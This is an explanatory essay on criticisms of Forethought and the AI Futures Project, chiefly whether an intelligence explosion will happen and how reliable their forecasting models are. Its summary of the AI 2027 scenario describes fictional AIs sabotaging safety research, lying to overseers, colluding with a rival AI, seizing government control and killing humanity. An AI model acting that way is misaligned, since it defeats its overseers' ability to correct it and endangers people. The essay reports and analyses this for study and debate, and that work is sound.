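# Criticisms of Research Institutes That Study the Intelligence Explosion

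## What are these institutes and what do they do?

Forethought and the AI Futures Project are small nonprofit research groups that study how the world should prepare for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI that can do AI research makes AI progress much faster, with each improvement helping to produce the next. Research today depends on trained people, whose numbers grow slowly. If software could do the researchers' work, a company could add researchers by running more copies of a program, and those copies could then improve the program.

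In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because of better algorithms alone, while the stock of computer chips stays the same. Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence; it counts as fast if it takes months and slow if it takes many years. Much of the practical worry is about a fast takeoff, because parliaments and treaty conferences can do little in a few months. Forethought calls its own subject macrostrategy, meaning research on which large-scale problems and decisions matter most for humanity's long-run future.

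### Forethought

Forethought began work in mid-2024 and launched publicly in March 2025. Its co-founders were Max Dalton, who directs it; Tom Davidson, who had earlier written reports on the future of AI at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy; Amrit Sidhu-Brar, who runs operations; and the philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill also co-founded effective altruism (EA), a movement and network of organisations that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Forethought's *About us* describes it as a nonprofit company in Oxford funded by private donations, and lists thirteen staff, nine of them researchers.

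The name causes some confusion because MacAskill founded an earlier group, the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, inside the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2018. It closed in 2024, according to the EA Forum's entry *Forethought Foundation*. The current group took over some of the old foundation's legal and administrative structure but has a new team and a different agenda.

Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) lists a broad range of likely research topics for 2026. One is the character of AI systems, such as how a model should respond when a user asks for help in gaining power, and whether instructions or virtues should guide it. Another is AI-enabled coups, in which a small group seizes power by using AI in place of the people whose cooperation it would otherwise need. The researchers also want to know when people could make deals with AI systems whose goals conflict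 with human ones, so that those systems have less reason to attempt a takeover. The list also includes the governance of outer space and what a really good future would require beyond avoiding catastrophe.

The founders know that some of this sounds like science fiction. At the launch, they said they wanted to stay small, let senior researchers choose their own questions, and judge ideas by plausibility and importance, even when respectable opinion finds them odd. If critics call the work speculative, the founders can reply that they chose it partly because more cautious institutions wouldn't take it on.

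### The AI Futures Project

Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project in Berkeley, California, in October 2024. He had worked on scenario planning in the governance division of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and resigned that April because he thought it was putting rapid product development ahead of safety. His group studies when an intelligence explosion might come and in what order things would happen, whereas Forethought mostly studies the problems one would bring.

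The AI Futures Project lists seven staff. Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, and Brendan Halstead are lead authors of its quantitative forecasting model. Romeo Dean forecasts the production and use of AI chips. Thomas Larsen, who previously founded the advocacy organisation Center for AI Policy, is the lead author of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from July 2026. In it, the group recommends an international deal to slow the race to superintelligence, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The group also runs tabletop exercises, role-playing sessions similar to military war games.

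### A company institute with similar questions

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a research unit in March 2026. Campus Technology's *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* describes a unit led by co-founder Jack Clark that combines three existing teams: one tests the limits of current systems, one studies how people use them, and one tracks effects on jobs and the economy. Its questions include how society should govern AI systems if AI begins improving AI, a process called recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion.

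The Anthropic Institute has access to information that only the builders of the most advanced systems hold, which neither nonprofit can match. It also belongs to a company that sells the technology, so the obvious complaint against it is a conflict of interest rather than dependence on a few philanthropists. A good part of its work concerns effects that people can already observe. Most of the criticism discussed below concerns the two nonprofits, which focus mainly on the intelligence explosion and ask donors to pay for studying it. Each has published a founding text that states its position at length.

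### A century in a decade

Forethought's founding text, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), came out on the day of the launch. Its argument starts from the fact that human research effort worldwide grows by about 4 per cent a year, while the research effort that AI could supply grows at least 25-fold a year, on the paper's estimate. The estimate is that high because running a model of given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year, and the computing power available for running models grows about two and a half times. AI's growth hardly affects total research effort while AI's share is tiny, but once AI can do as much research as all human researchers together, the total takes on AI's growth rate.

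In the paper's conservative scenario, training runs stop growing at that point and efficiency gains slow down. AI research effort still grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In a simple growth model that accounts for discoveries getting harder to find, fitting a century of technological progress into ten years requires roughly a 1,000-fold increase in research effort. Slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment might raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, still far below ten million. The paper rates a century's progress or more in a decade as "more likely than not". Such progress would not require a software intelligence explosion, to which the paper gives roughly even odds, but it would require AI to match human researchers, which the paper expects within two decades, perhaps much sooner.

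Such speed would be a problem because people would not speed up along with technology. The paper illustrates this by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten years, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Decisions of comparable weight would arrive in quick succession, and the paper calls the most important of them "grand challenges". These include an AI takeover, new biological weapons, swarms of insect-sized drones, dictators who no longer need loyal soldiers or officials, regimes that lock in their values for good, the moral status of digital minds, the division of resources in space, and AI-generated persuasion that damages public reasoning. The list also includes opportunities, such as shared abundance and better tools for making agreements.

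The paper addresses the objection that most of this work can be left to superintelligence. If superintelligence turns against humanity, the other challenges no longer matter, and if it is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals people intended for it, it can solve them better than anyone alive today. The paper accepts this for some topics, such as nanotechnology, where most preparation can wait, but argues that other challenges will arrive too early to hand over. A group might seize a government with AI of middling ability, and no later superintelligence would undo the coup if the plotters controlled it. Some opportunities will also disappear. While neither the United States nor China knows who will lead, both could agree to share the future's power and resources, because each may prefer a guaranteed fifth to a one-in-five chance of everything, but a clear winner would have no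 reason to sign. Early work can also affect how soon officials are able to use advanced AI advice, and who else gets access to it.

### The story of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds AI to speed up its own research and stays a few months ahead of a Chinese rival, DeepCent. Scott Alexander, a blogger, volunteered to rewrite the material in a livelier style. In the story, OpenBrain's algorithms are improving 50 per cent faster by early 2026 than they would without AI help. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of a model called Agent-2. In March, OpenBrain has Agent-3, a superhuman programmer. By September it has Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any human, and 300,000 copies of it make a year's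 worth of algorithmic progress every week.

Agent-4 does not share the goals its makers tried to give it. It plans to build a successor loyal to itself, and OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that it is sabotaging their research. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4 when DeepCent is only two months behind. The story splits into two versions, depending on how they vote.

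In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which uses its charm and advice to gain control of the American government. The American and Chinese systems stage a peace agreement that is really a bargain between themselves, and in mid-2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. Researchers cut the copies of Agent-4 off from one another, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the system down. They replace it with a series of models, Safer-1 to Safer-4, the early ones of which reason in plain English that humans can check. Humanity survives and grows rich, but the slowdown lasts only a few months before the race with China resumes, a very small group of people ends up controlling the AI, and the eventual treaty with China contains a secret deal between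 the two countries' systems.

Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario a forecast and say that neither ending is a recommendation. They describe their goal as "predictive accuracy". They wrote it period by period, asking each time what would happen next, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The title misled some readers about the date. In November 2025 the group added a note explaining that 2027 had been its single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do). Its median estimates, the dates by which it thought such AI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later.

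### From research to decisions

Neither institute builds AI or makes law, so any good they do must come through other people. In *Forethought has room for more funding*, Dalton sets out Forethought's theory of change, the charity term for how work is supposed to produce results. Forethought first researches how to navigate the arrival of superintelligence, then helps people address the problems that turn up. Dalton calls this a "high variance bet", meaning that much of the work may come to nothing while a little of it matters a great deal.

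The planned work on AI-enabled coups shows how the second step might go. Having described the danger, Forethought wants to support technical research on detecting secret loyalties, where someone has trained an AI system to covertly serve one person or faction. It also wants AI companies to add safeguards against such tampering to their security rules. It would hand questions about military command structures to organisations better placed to pursue them. Forethought writes mainly for specialists in think tanks, companies and government, and says its research has already informed AI companies' plans.

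Timing matters a lot in this plan. A researcher who starts on a neglected question early may have an answer ready when an official or executive suddenly needs one, and the same answer may be useless two years later. Forethought points to predecessors that worked this way and have since closed: the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, both at the University of Oxford, and Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team. Forethought thinks these early researchers got many things wrong but some important things right. It thinks the same kind of work could achieve more now, because people in the US government, AI companies and regulators are already interested in such ideas and can put them into practice.

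The AI Futures Project relies more on the public. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that writing a whole scenario reveals questions and connections that a list of risks would leave out, and that concrete predictions let everyone check years later who was right. They invited opponents to publish rival scenarios and planned to offer thousands of dollars in prizes for the best. *AI 2040: Plan A* goes beyond describing what may happen and recommends what governments should do.

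### The five objections

Critics of this work make five main objections:

1. The institutes' research depends on a disputed premise, that AI will soon accelerate research, including research on AI itself, faster than society can adapt.
2. A few donors pay for most of the work, which gives them too much influence over the questions it covers and the answers it can afford to reach.
3. Staff, reviewers and supporters come largely from effective altruism and the circles around it, so shared assumptions go unchallenged.
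4. The research is speculative, and its use to people who make policy is uncertain.
5. Vivid accounts of a contest for superintelligence may encourage companies and governments to race for it.

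## Does their work depend on an intelligence explosion that may not happen?

Both institutes expect AI to take over a growing share of AI research. An intelligence explosion also requires each round of improvement to bring the next one sooner. Better AI tends to do this by adding research effort, but researchers in most fields find that discoveries get harder once the easy ones have been made. Critics of the premise mostly think that this growing difficulty will outweigh the added effort, or that some part of the work will stay slow and hold back the rest.

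### The case for a feedback loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out Forethought's argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They begin with an AI company whose systems can do all of its research. Any improvement in the company's algorithms then lets it run more AI researchers, or better ones, on the chips it already owns, and those researchers look for the next improvement. Progress will still slow if each improvement takes much more effort to find than the one before, so the argument depends on how much better software gets for a given increase in research effort, which people can try to measure.

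Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, built a fuller model on this argument. They write S for the level of AI software. S doubles when a company can run twice as many copies of an AI on the same chips, or makes an equally useful gain in the AI's speed or ability. In its simplest form, the model makes the growth rate of S proportional to

(research effort)^λ × S^(−β)

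The exponent λ (lambda) allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and is below 1 if twice as many researchers produce less than twice the progress. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software advances. Once AI does the research, research effort rises in step with S, so the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up if λ is larger than β, which means the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

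Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of software takes four months. If r is 1.25, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last, and the tenth takes a little over one month. The equation would then give infinitely many doublings in about 31 months. That is impossible, so the full model adds a ceiling on how good software can get and lowers r as software approaches it. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the last, and the tenth takes 19 months. A fairly small difference in r therefore determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

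Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. The full model accounts for this with a third exponent, α (alpha), which is below 1 when a fixed supply of chips makes extra thinking less useful. The formula becomes r = λα/β, so a shortage of computing power for experiments lowers r.

### How high are the returns?

Davidson and Houlden start from data that the research group Epoch AI collected on computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. Each time the number of researchers in the field doubled, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times. They then make five adjustments to this figure to estimate the equivalent for general AI research in the near future.

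| Step | Reason | Running estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Computer-vision data | 1.4 |
| Smarter models | Efficient training produces abler AI as well as more copies | 2.8 |
| Gains after training | Fine-tuning, better prompts and added tools improve a finished model | 4 |
| Fixed computing power for experiments | Past researchers could run more experiments every year | 3 |
| Fixed scale of hardware | Past researchers found easy gains each time hardware grew | 1.7 |
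| Worsening returns up to 2030 | Software moves closer to its limits | 1.2 |

They treat 1.2 as the midpoint and allow for an error of a factor of three either way, which gives a range from 0.4 to 3.6. About 60 per cent of that range lies above 1 on their logarithmic scale. Their 60 per cent probability that progress will accelerate therefore follows from their choice of midpoint and margin of error.

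The midpoint also depends heavily on single steps. Leaving out the doubling for smarter models lowers it to about 0.6, while leaving out the correction for a fixed scale of hardware raises it to about 2. The doubling is a compromise between estimates of about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Anyone who distrusts the doubling has good reason to doubt that r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden describe the whole model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

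For the first year or so, though, r matters less than you would expect from the algebra. The simulation starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden guess that this would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it has been recently, with a median of 8. They also assume that software accounts for half of recent AI progress and more computing power for the other half. At the median, the company would therefore make about four years of overall AI progress in one year, even if r is exactly 1 and it adds no chips.

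With Davidson and Houlden's median values for the other exponents, each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last if r is 1.2, and about 5 per cent more if r is 0.8. A critic who shows that r is slightly below 1 has therefore ruled out a runaway process but not a year of very fast progress. Davidson and Houlden's main forecast is a 60 per cent chance that better software alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and a 20 per cent chance that it will compress more than ten.

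### Do good ideas run out?

Before Forethought existed, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) made a broad case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He accepts for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but rejects the claim that their intelligence will then grow faster and faster until it exceeds ours by several orders of magnitude. He argues that such an unusual claim needs very strong evidence, and he thinks its defenders have offered very little.

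Thorstad cites evidence that research productivity has fallen. In the 1950s, the American drug regulator approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s it approved fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies put far more labour and money into the work, and research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad sees no reason why AI should escape this pattern, because an AI doing the research would also find the easy discoveries already made.

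Forethought's model already includes this effect, since β measures it. The question is how large the effect is, and Thorstad's example of computer chips counts against the objection. If productivity fell eighteenfold while chips improved at a steady rate, research effort must have risen about eighteenfold, which is a little over four doublings. In the same 43 years the transistor count doubled more than 21 times, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of the transistor count, an r of about 5. Falling productivity alone therefore doesn't show that a feedback loop would fade.

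Thorstad also argues that a chip with a million times as many transistors isn't a million times as intelligent. He notes that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. This pattern depends partly on the choice of scale. In chess, each extra 400 rating points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio. But Thorstad is right that someone has to convert computing gains into useful intelligence, and Forethought does so at the shaky step where the estimate of r doubles.

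Thorstad also examines two well-known defences of the idea. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that small gains in design ability lead to large gains in what people design, citing Alan Turing and the computer as an example. Thorstad answers that one moment early in the history of computing can't show that returns will stay high over many later rounds of improvement. In the book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagined AI doubling in ability every 18 months with no increase in effort, in line with past trends in computing. But the effort behind those trends had grown enormously.

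Davidson and Houlden avoid Bostrom's mistake because they divide the gains in software by the growth in research effort. They are more vulnerable to the complaint against Chalmers, because they extrapolate from the record of one branch of AI to a period in which software might improve by many factors of ten. They expect returns to fall during that period, and in their median case progress accelerates at first, then begins to slow after training efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten. Thorstad disputes very long, sustained growth, so this milder forecast could be correct even if he is right.

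### Would slow tasks hold back everything else?

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a process can get when only some of its parts speed up. If one per cent of the work stays at its old speed, the whole process can become at most 100 times faster, however fast the rest goes. Steve Newman applied the law to the AI Futures Project's scenario in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*.

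The forecast behind *AI 2027* first estimates how long human researchers would need without AI help or extra chips. On its median estimates, they would take about 3.4 years to get from a superhuman programmer to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly an AI that can do the job of the best human AI researcher faster and more cheaply. They would need another 19 years to build an AI vastly better than any human at AI research, and 95 more to reach superintelligence. The scenario shortens these times by assuming that AI speeds up the work 5-fold at the start, 25-fold at SAR, 250-fold at the next stage and 2,000-fold at the end. If 0.4 per cent of the work stayed at human speed, a 250-fold speed-up would require the rest to take no time.

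Newman doubted that any process as messy as AI research could come so close to perfection. Besides designing experiments, companies collect and clean data, build tests, manage training runs and check for safety problems. He imagined 200 such activities, with AI giving little help on ten of them. If those ten make up one per cent of the work, they cap the speed-up at 100-fold.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied that Newman had misread the milestones. An AI counts as an SAR only if it can do the whole job of the best human researchers, including any task that would otherwise be the bottleneck. The systems also run about 30 times as fast as people. Even if they were no better than humans at Newman's ten awkward activities, they would finish them in a thirtieth of the time, and the cap would rise from 100-fold to 3,000-fold. Greenblatt compared this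 with pure mathematics, which also involves many different tasks. He would expect more than a thousandfold speed-up from a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all running at a thousand times normal speed.

Newman agreed that his use of Amdahl's law had rested largely on that misreading. He then questioned an earlier step, how long it would take people to build an SAR. The broader the definition of an SAR, the more an AI has to master, and the longer building one may take. Companies might spend years with AI that is brilliant at coding but poor at choosing which experiment to run, and a huge number of fast copies of it might add very little. Lifland, for the AI Futures Project, expects AI's abilities to be less uneven because he thinks judgement about research carries over well from one area to another. Neither side offered measurements to settle the point.

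Greenblatt thought the speed-ups in *AI 2027* were too high and its estimates of human working time somewhat too long, and on balance he expected a slower takeoff. He also thought Newman had overlooked the more serious bottleneck, the limited supply of computing power for experiments.

### Limits on computing power

A million AI researchers with the same chips as a thousand human researchers would each have very little computing power to test ideas. Davidson and Houlden account for this in their model, where a 900-fold increase in research labour makes software progress only about 15 times faster. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast speeds it up by a further factor of 5.5.

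The other evidence for their speed-up comes from AI researchers. One survey asked five of them how much faster overall AI progress would become with this much extra labour. Their answers ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold and averaged about 5-fold, which would mean software progress about ten times faster. The AI Futures Project asked researchers how they would manage with a tenth of their computing power, and they expected to work about 40 per cent more slowly. From this and a few other assumptions, the group estimated a 21-fold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious median of 8-fold. Five people's guesses about a situation nobody has experienced are weak evidence, but Davidson and Houlden's estimate does take the shortage of chips into account.

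Forethought's model could still be wrong about what happens when labour becomes extremely abundant. It assumes that thinking can always substitute for experiments to some extent, so more researchers always increase progress, even with the same chips. But thinking and experiments may be more like cooks and ovens, where extra cooks help only until every oven is full. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which the model sets at 1. At any value below 1, the chips put a hard upper limit on the speed of research, and the feedback loop would eventually run into it.

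Davidson and Houlden report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt a software intelligence explosion would go very far, and expect algorithms to improve by no more than about a factor of ten before it stops. Davidson and Houlden themselves forecast several factors of ten. Greenblatt gave a reason for expecting the larger number. He guesses that the best employees of an AI company use computing power about ten times as well as typical ones. If AI surpasses the best employees by the same factor, and then by that factor again, it might get 100 times as much out of each chip as they do. That extends the pattern beyond anything people have observed, but Greenblatt thinks it is reasonable because he sees no sign of the gains tapering off among human researchers.

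### Does progress in AI become progress elsewhere?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse rely on a different comparison, claiming that AI's research effort is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. The comparison is uneven because it counts every gain from cheaper computing and better algorithms toward AI's growth but makes no matching allowance for the faster computers and better tools that human researchers also get. The parts of the estimate are also connected, since investors would have less reason to pay for more chips if algorithms stopped improving.

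But the conclusion requires far less than a factor of 500. Even their stricter requirement for a century of progress in a decade, a 10,000-fold rise in research effort, means growth of only about 2.5-fold a year, or roughly 38 times the human growth rate. The argument would still hold if the claimed advantage were cut by nine-tenths, but not if growth were a hundred times slower. MacAskill and Moorhouse correctly note that research effort would still grow much faster than it does today in that case, but growth of about a quarter each year would not produce a century's progress in ten years.

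The more important question is when AI can do nearly all the thinking that research requires, since its rapid growth makes little difference until then. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse pointed out that within 18 months AI had gone from little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions to beating experts. The length of the machine-learning tasks it could finish was also doubling about every seven months. Newman objected that such tests consist mostly of tidy, self-contained problems, and that problems that are easy to mark are probably also easy to train for. AI's test scores had improved much faster than its usefulness in ordinary work. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this gap exists, but they expect companies to close it because doing so would be so profitable.

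A related objection is that people, organisations and institutions adapt slowly to new technology. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will therefore take decades to change the economy. This is a much better argument against sudden change in hospitals or factories than against a feedback loop inside an AI company, which can adopt its own tools the day they work. A software intelligence explosion could happen inside such a company, out of public view, while the rest of the economy changed slowly, at least for a time.

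### Evidence from 2026

For most of this debate, both sides argued about a kind of AI that nobody had built. By 2026 they could examine what AI was doing inside AI companies, though outsiders could see only part of it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible trend lines on four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration on three. It traced the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. This finding doesn't show that AI was doing the research, because a new method can speed up progress whether humans or AI discover it.

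Early in the year, the evidence for that looked modest. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. A strong new model from Anthropic might have been the start of an acceleration, or just the result of an unusually large increase in computing power.

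Anthropic's own evidence also had weaknesses. In May, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed what the company had written about AI research in its February risk report. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of its models. METR thought the answers were of little use for judging the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. It also criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate a lot well before AI could do all of it.

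By November, METR's own estimate was much higher, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project inferred from this that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*. The group had not expected this and changed its forecasts.

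Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7-fold increase in the overall rate of progress requires much more than employees getting 1.7 times as much done, because the supply of chips limits what extra work can achieve. As a rough guide, under the median values in Forethought's model, a company would need about six times as many researchers, or researchers who thought about three times as fast, to make software progress 1.7 times faster.

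Anthropic has also published a chart of how far AI has automated different research tasks over time. This is close to what Newman suggested tracking in 2025, which was whether AI helped with a steadily wider range of research work or only with a few tasks such as coding. Lifland and colleagues extended the chart's trend and projected an SAR in late 2027. Anthropic sells the AI that the data describe, and the trend may not continue, but the range of automated work has been widening.

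Any sceptic who said in 2025 that AI was not speeding up AI research in any important way would now have to explain why METR is wrong. But even if METR's estimate is correct, we can't infer from it whether r is above 1. A new tool can double the speed of research once without speeding it up any further. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of how this could happen with AI, the first generation of AI researchers doubles the ability of the next, the second achieves only a 1.5-fold gain, and later gains keep shrinking.

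Telling a single boost from a self-sustaining loop would take a series of measurements and some way to subtract the effect of new chips. In one version of their calculation, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, a steep rise in six months. But AI companies were buying more computing power throughout this period, and a software intelligence explosion, by definition, has to continue without it. Leading companies are unlikely to stop buying chips to test whether the speedup would continue.

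### What would survive a slower takeoff

*AI 2027* would be weakened the most if there were no intelligence explosion. The early part of the story could happen without a feedback loop. When Lifland and colleagues extended the recent rate of progress in a straight line, with no further acceleration from automation, they still got an SAR by the end of 2027. The later part depends on that AI doing decades of research in months. Without the loop, OpenBrain would still have Agent-4 and might still find evidence of sabotage, but its safety team could have years to investigate, and a Chinese company two months behind would be much less of a reason to hurry. Davidson's more recent toy model has the same limitation, since it puts superintelligence about a year away only if a software intelligence explosion takes place.

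*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* holds up much better against this criticism, because MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario doesn't include a software feedback loop. In that scenario, AI research effort rises ten-million-fold because there are 1,000 times as many chips for running AI, each doing 10,000 times as much useful work.

These numbers are generous for a scenario that they call conservative. If software efficiency improved only 100-fold over the decade, research effort would still rise 100,000-fold, ten times their stricter requirement. If efficiency didn't improve at all, the extra chips would raise research effort 1,000-fold. That would be just about enough if research needed only thinking, but it is a tenth of what they think it would take once slow experiments and scarce equipment are included. The conclusion can therefore hold without a feedback loop, but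 it needs continued progress in software and a great many new chips.

It also depends on that tenfold allowance for physical work being about right. If laboratories, drug trials and pilot plants firmly limit progress, adding AI researchers would not remove that limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that a century of progress doesn't have to be spread evenly across fields. Mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could advance quickly even if medicine and particle physics made no progress.

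This defends the average but somewhat weakens the rest of the paper. A century of progress concentrated in mathematics and software would bring some of the paper's grand challenges, such as AI-generated persuasion and questions about the moral status of digital minds. It would do much less to bring swarms of tiny drones or a contest for resources in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the physical problems to follow because AI would also design robots, which would then build factories and more robots. They call this an industrial explosion and expect it to start fairly gradually, since people would have to help build the first machines. Forethought's work on space governance depends heavily on this industrial explosion.

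Much of Forethought's other work doesn't depend on a particular speed of AI progress. An AI-enabled coup becomes possible once AI can replace the people who might refuse to cooperate, whether that takes six months or fifteen years. A slow takeoff would make such a coup harder, because rivals could catch up and legislatures could pass laws in the meantime. Still, a method for detecting secret loyalties in AI systems would be useful to any government that relied on AI. Research on the character of AI systems depends even less on an intelligence explosion, since companies already have to decide how their models should behave.

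*AI 2040: Plan A* depends partly on when superintelligence would arrive. A deal to delay it until 2040 would achieve very little if it wasn't going to arrive before then. The AI Futures Project's call for an urgent pause likewise rests on its view that an SAR is probably coming in 2027. If progress were slower, rules that let governments check what AI companies are doing would still be useful, but a pause would be harder to justify.

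A slower takeoff would also weaken the case for paying specialists to study these problems now. If the changes took several decades, universities and government departments could work on each one as it appeared, with better evidence. But this would justify doing without the two institutes only if we could be fairly confident that the takeoff will be slow, and neither the estimates of r nor METR's finding supports that confidence. The two institutes together employ about twenty people. That is a small expense against a possibility that Forethought puts at roughly even odds, and it could still be worthwhile if the true odds were much lower.

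## How reliable are their forecasts and models?

Forethought mostly gives rough odds, whereas the AI Futures Project publishes dates and the code behind them, which are easy to check. Within weeks of the release of *AI 2027*, readers had rerun the group's timelines model with different inputs and started finding problems. Correcting those problems eventually moved one version of the forecast by more than two years.

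### Extending a trend

The model estimated when an AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any programming job the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extended a trend from METR, which times skilled people on computing tasks and tests which of those tasks AI systems can finish. A system's 80 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the system succeeds four times out of five. The simulation began in early 2025 with a 15-minute horizon that doubled every four and a half months. Each forecaster guessed what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years, and Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the forecast with him, chose a month and a half.

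With steady doubling, it takes a little over 16 doublings, or about six years, to get from 15 minutes to ten years of work (roughly 20,000 hours). But the forecasters put 45 per cent of the weight on a superexponential curve, meaning one that rises faster than exponential growth. On their curve each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before, so the same 16 doublings took about three years. Adding up all the shrinking intervals gives

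4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

after which the horizon is infinite. The model stopped using the curve once the AI was good enough to count as a superhuman coder, so it never had to make sense of an infinite horizon. It also allowed some months for making the AI cheap and fast, and it sped up progress along the way as AI began to help with research.

The group preferred the other version, called "benchmarks and gaps". It started from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, then added time for each remaining difference between doing well on tests and doing an engineer's whole job.

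### A sloth with an abacus

Peter Johnson, a reader who posted his criticism on Reddit, started the simulation from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most common arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. He said that by this logic even "a sloth with an abacus" would become human-level AI within a few years.

This is because the sum above doesn't include the starting horizon. The first 36 doublings, from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes, take 44 of the 45 months, and the horizon grows from 15 minutes to infinity in the last month.

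Kokotajlo and colleagues admitted building the curve in a "quick-and-dirty way", but said nobody should apply it to a sloth, because the reasons for expecting faster-than-exponential growth don't hold for something so weak. They later added that anyone who starts from a weaker system should also start with a longer doubling time, which moves the whole curve to the right.

That is a reasonable repair. Johnson's sloth still shows how much of the superexponential forecast came from two numbers, the current doubling time and the 10 per cent, though it doesn't prove that AI's horizon will grow at a steady rate. With 5 per cent instead of 10, the infinite horizon would be 90 months away instead of 45. The published model used exactly 10 per cent in every superexponential run.

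### Running the curve backwards

The most detailed critique came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. A believable growth curve should roughly match past data, so titotal ran the simulation backwards. The superexponential curve fit METR's earlier measurements badly. The part of the model that covered AI's effect on research speed did even worse, since it implied that in 2022 AI had slowed research to about 0.6 times its normal speed.

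Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025), in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, traced much of this to a bug. The model assumed that AI made research 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed. To fill in the values between, the code used the geometric mean, which made research 3.06 times as fast at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to average only the part of each speed above 1, which would have made research 1.87 times as fast. The mistake more than doubled AI's contribution at the halfway point, and correcting it made the median date nine months later. The superexponential curve then fitted the past much better, but Lifland and Kokotajlo attributed this largely to luck, because they hadn't tested the fit before publishing.

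Even a good fit would be weak evidence, because METR's graph had only 11 data points. titotal drew two curves that matched them about equally well, but by 2030 one had gone to infinity and the other had reached a few months. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed with this point and said it would have suited their own blog.

They give two arguments for the superexponential curve. First, METR defines the length of a task as the time a person needs for it, so an AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If a finite amount of progress can produce such an AI, the doublings must get easier at some point. Second, they argue that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, whereas going from a thousand years to two thousand mostly takes planning and noticing mistakes. Those skills carry over between projects, so progress in them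 should be faster.

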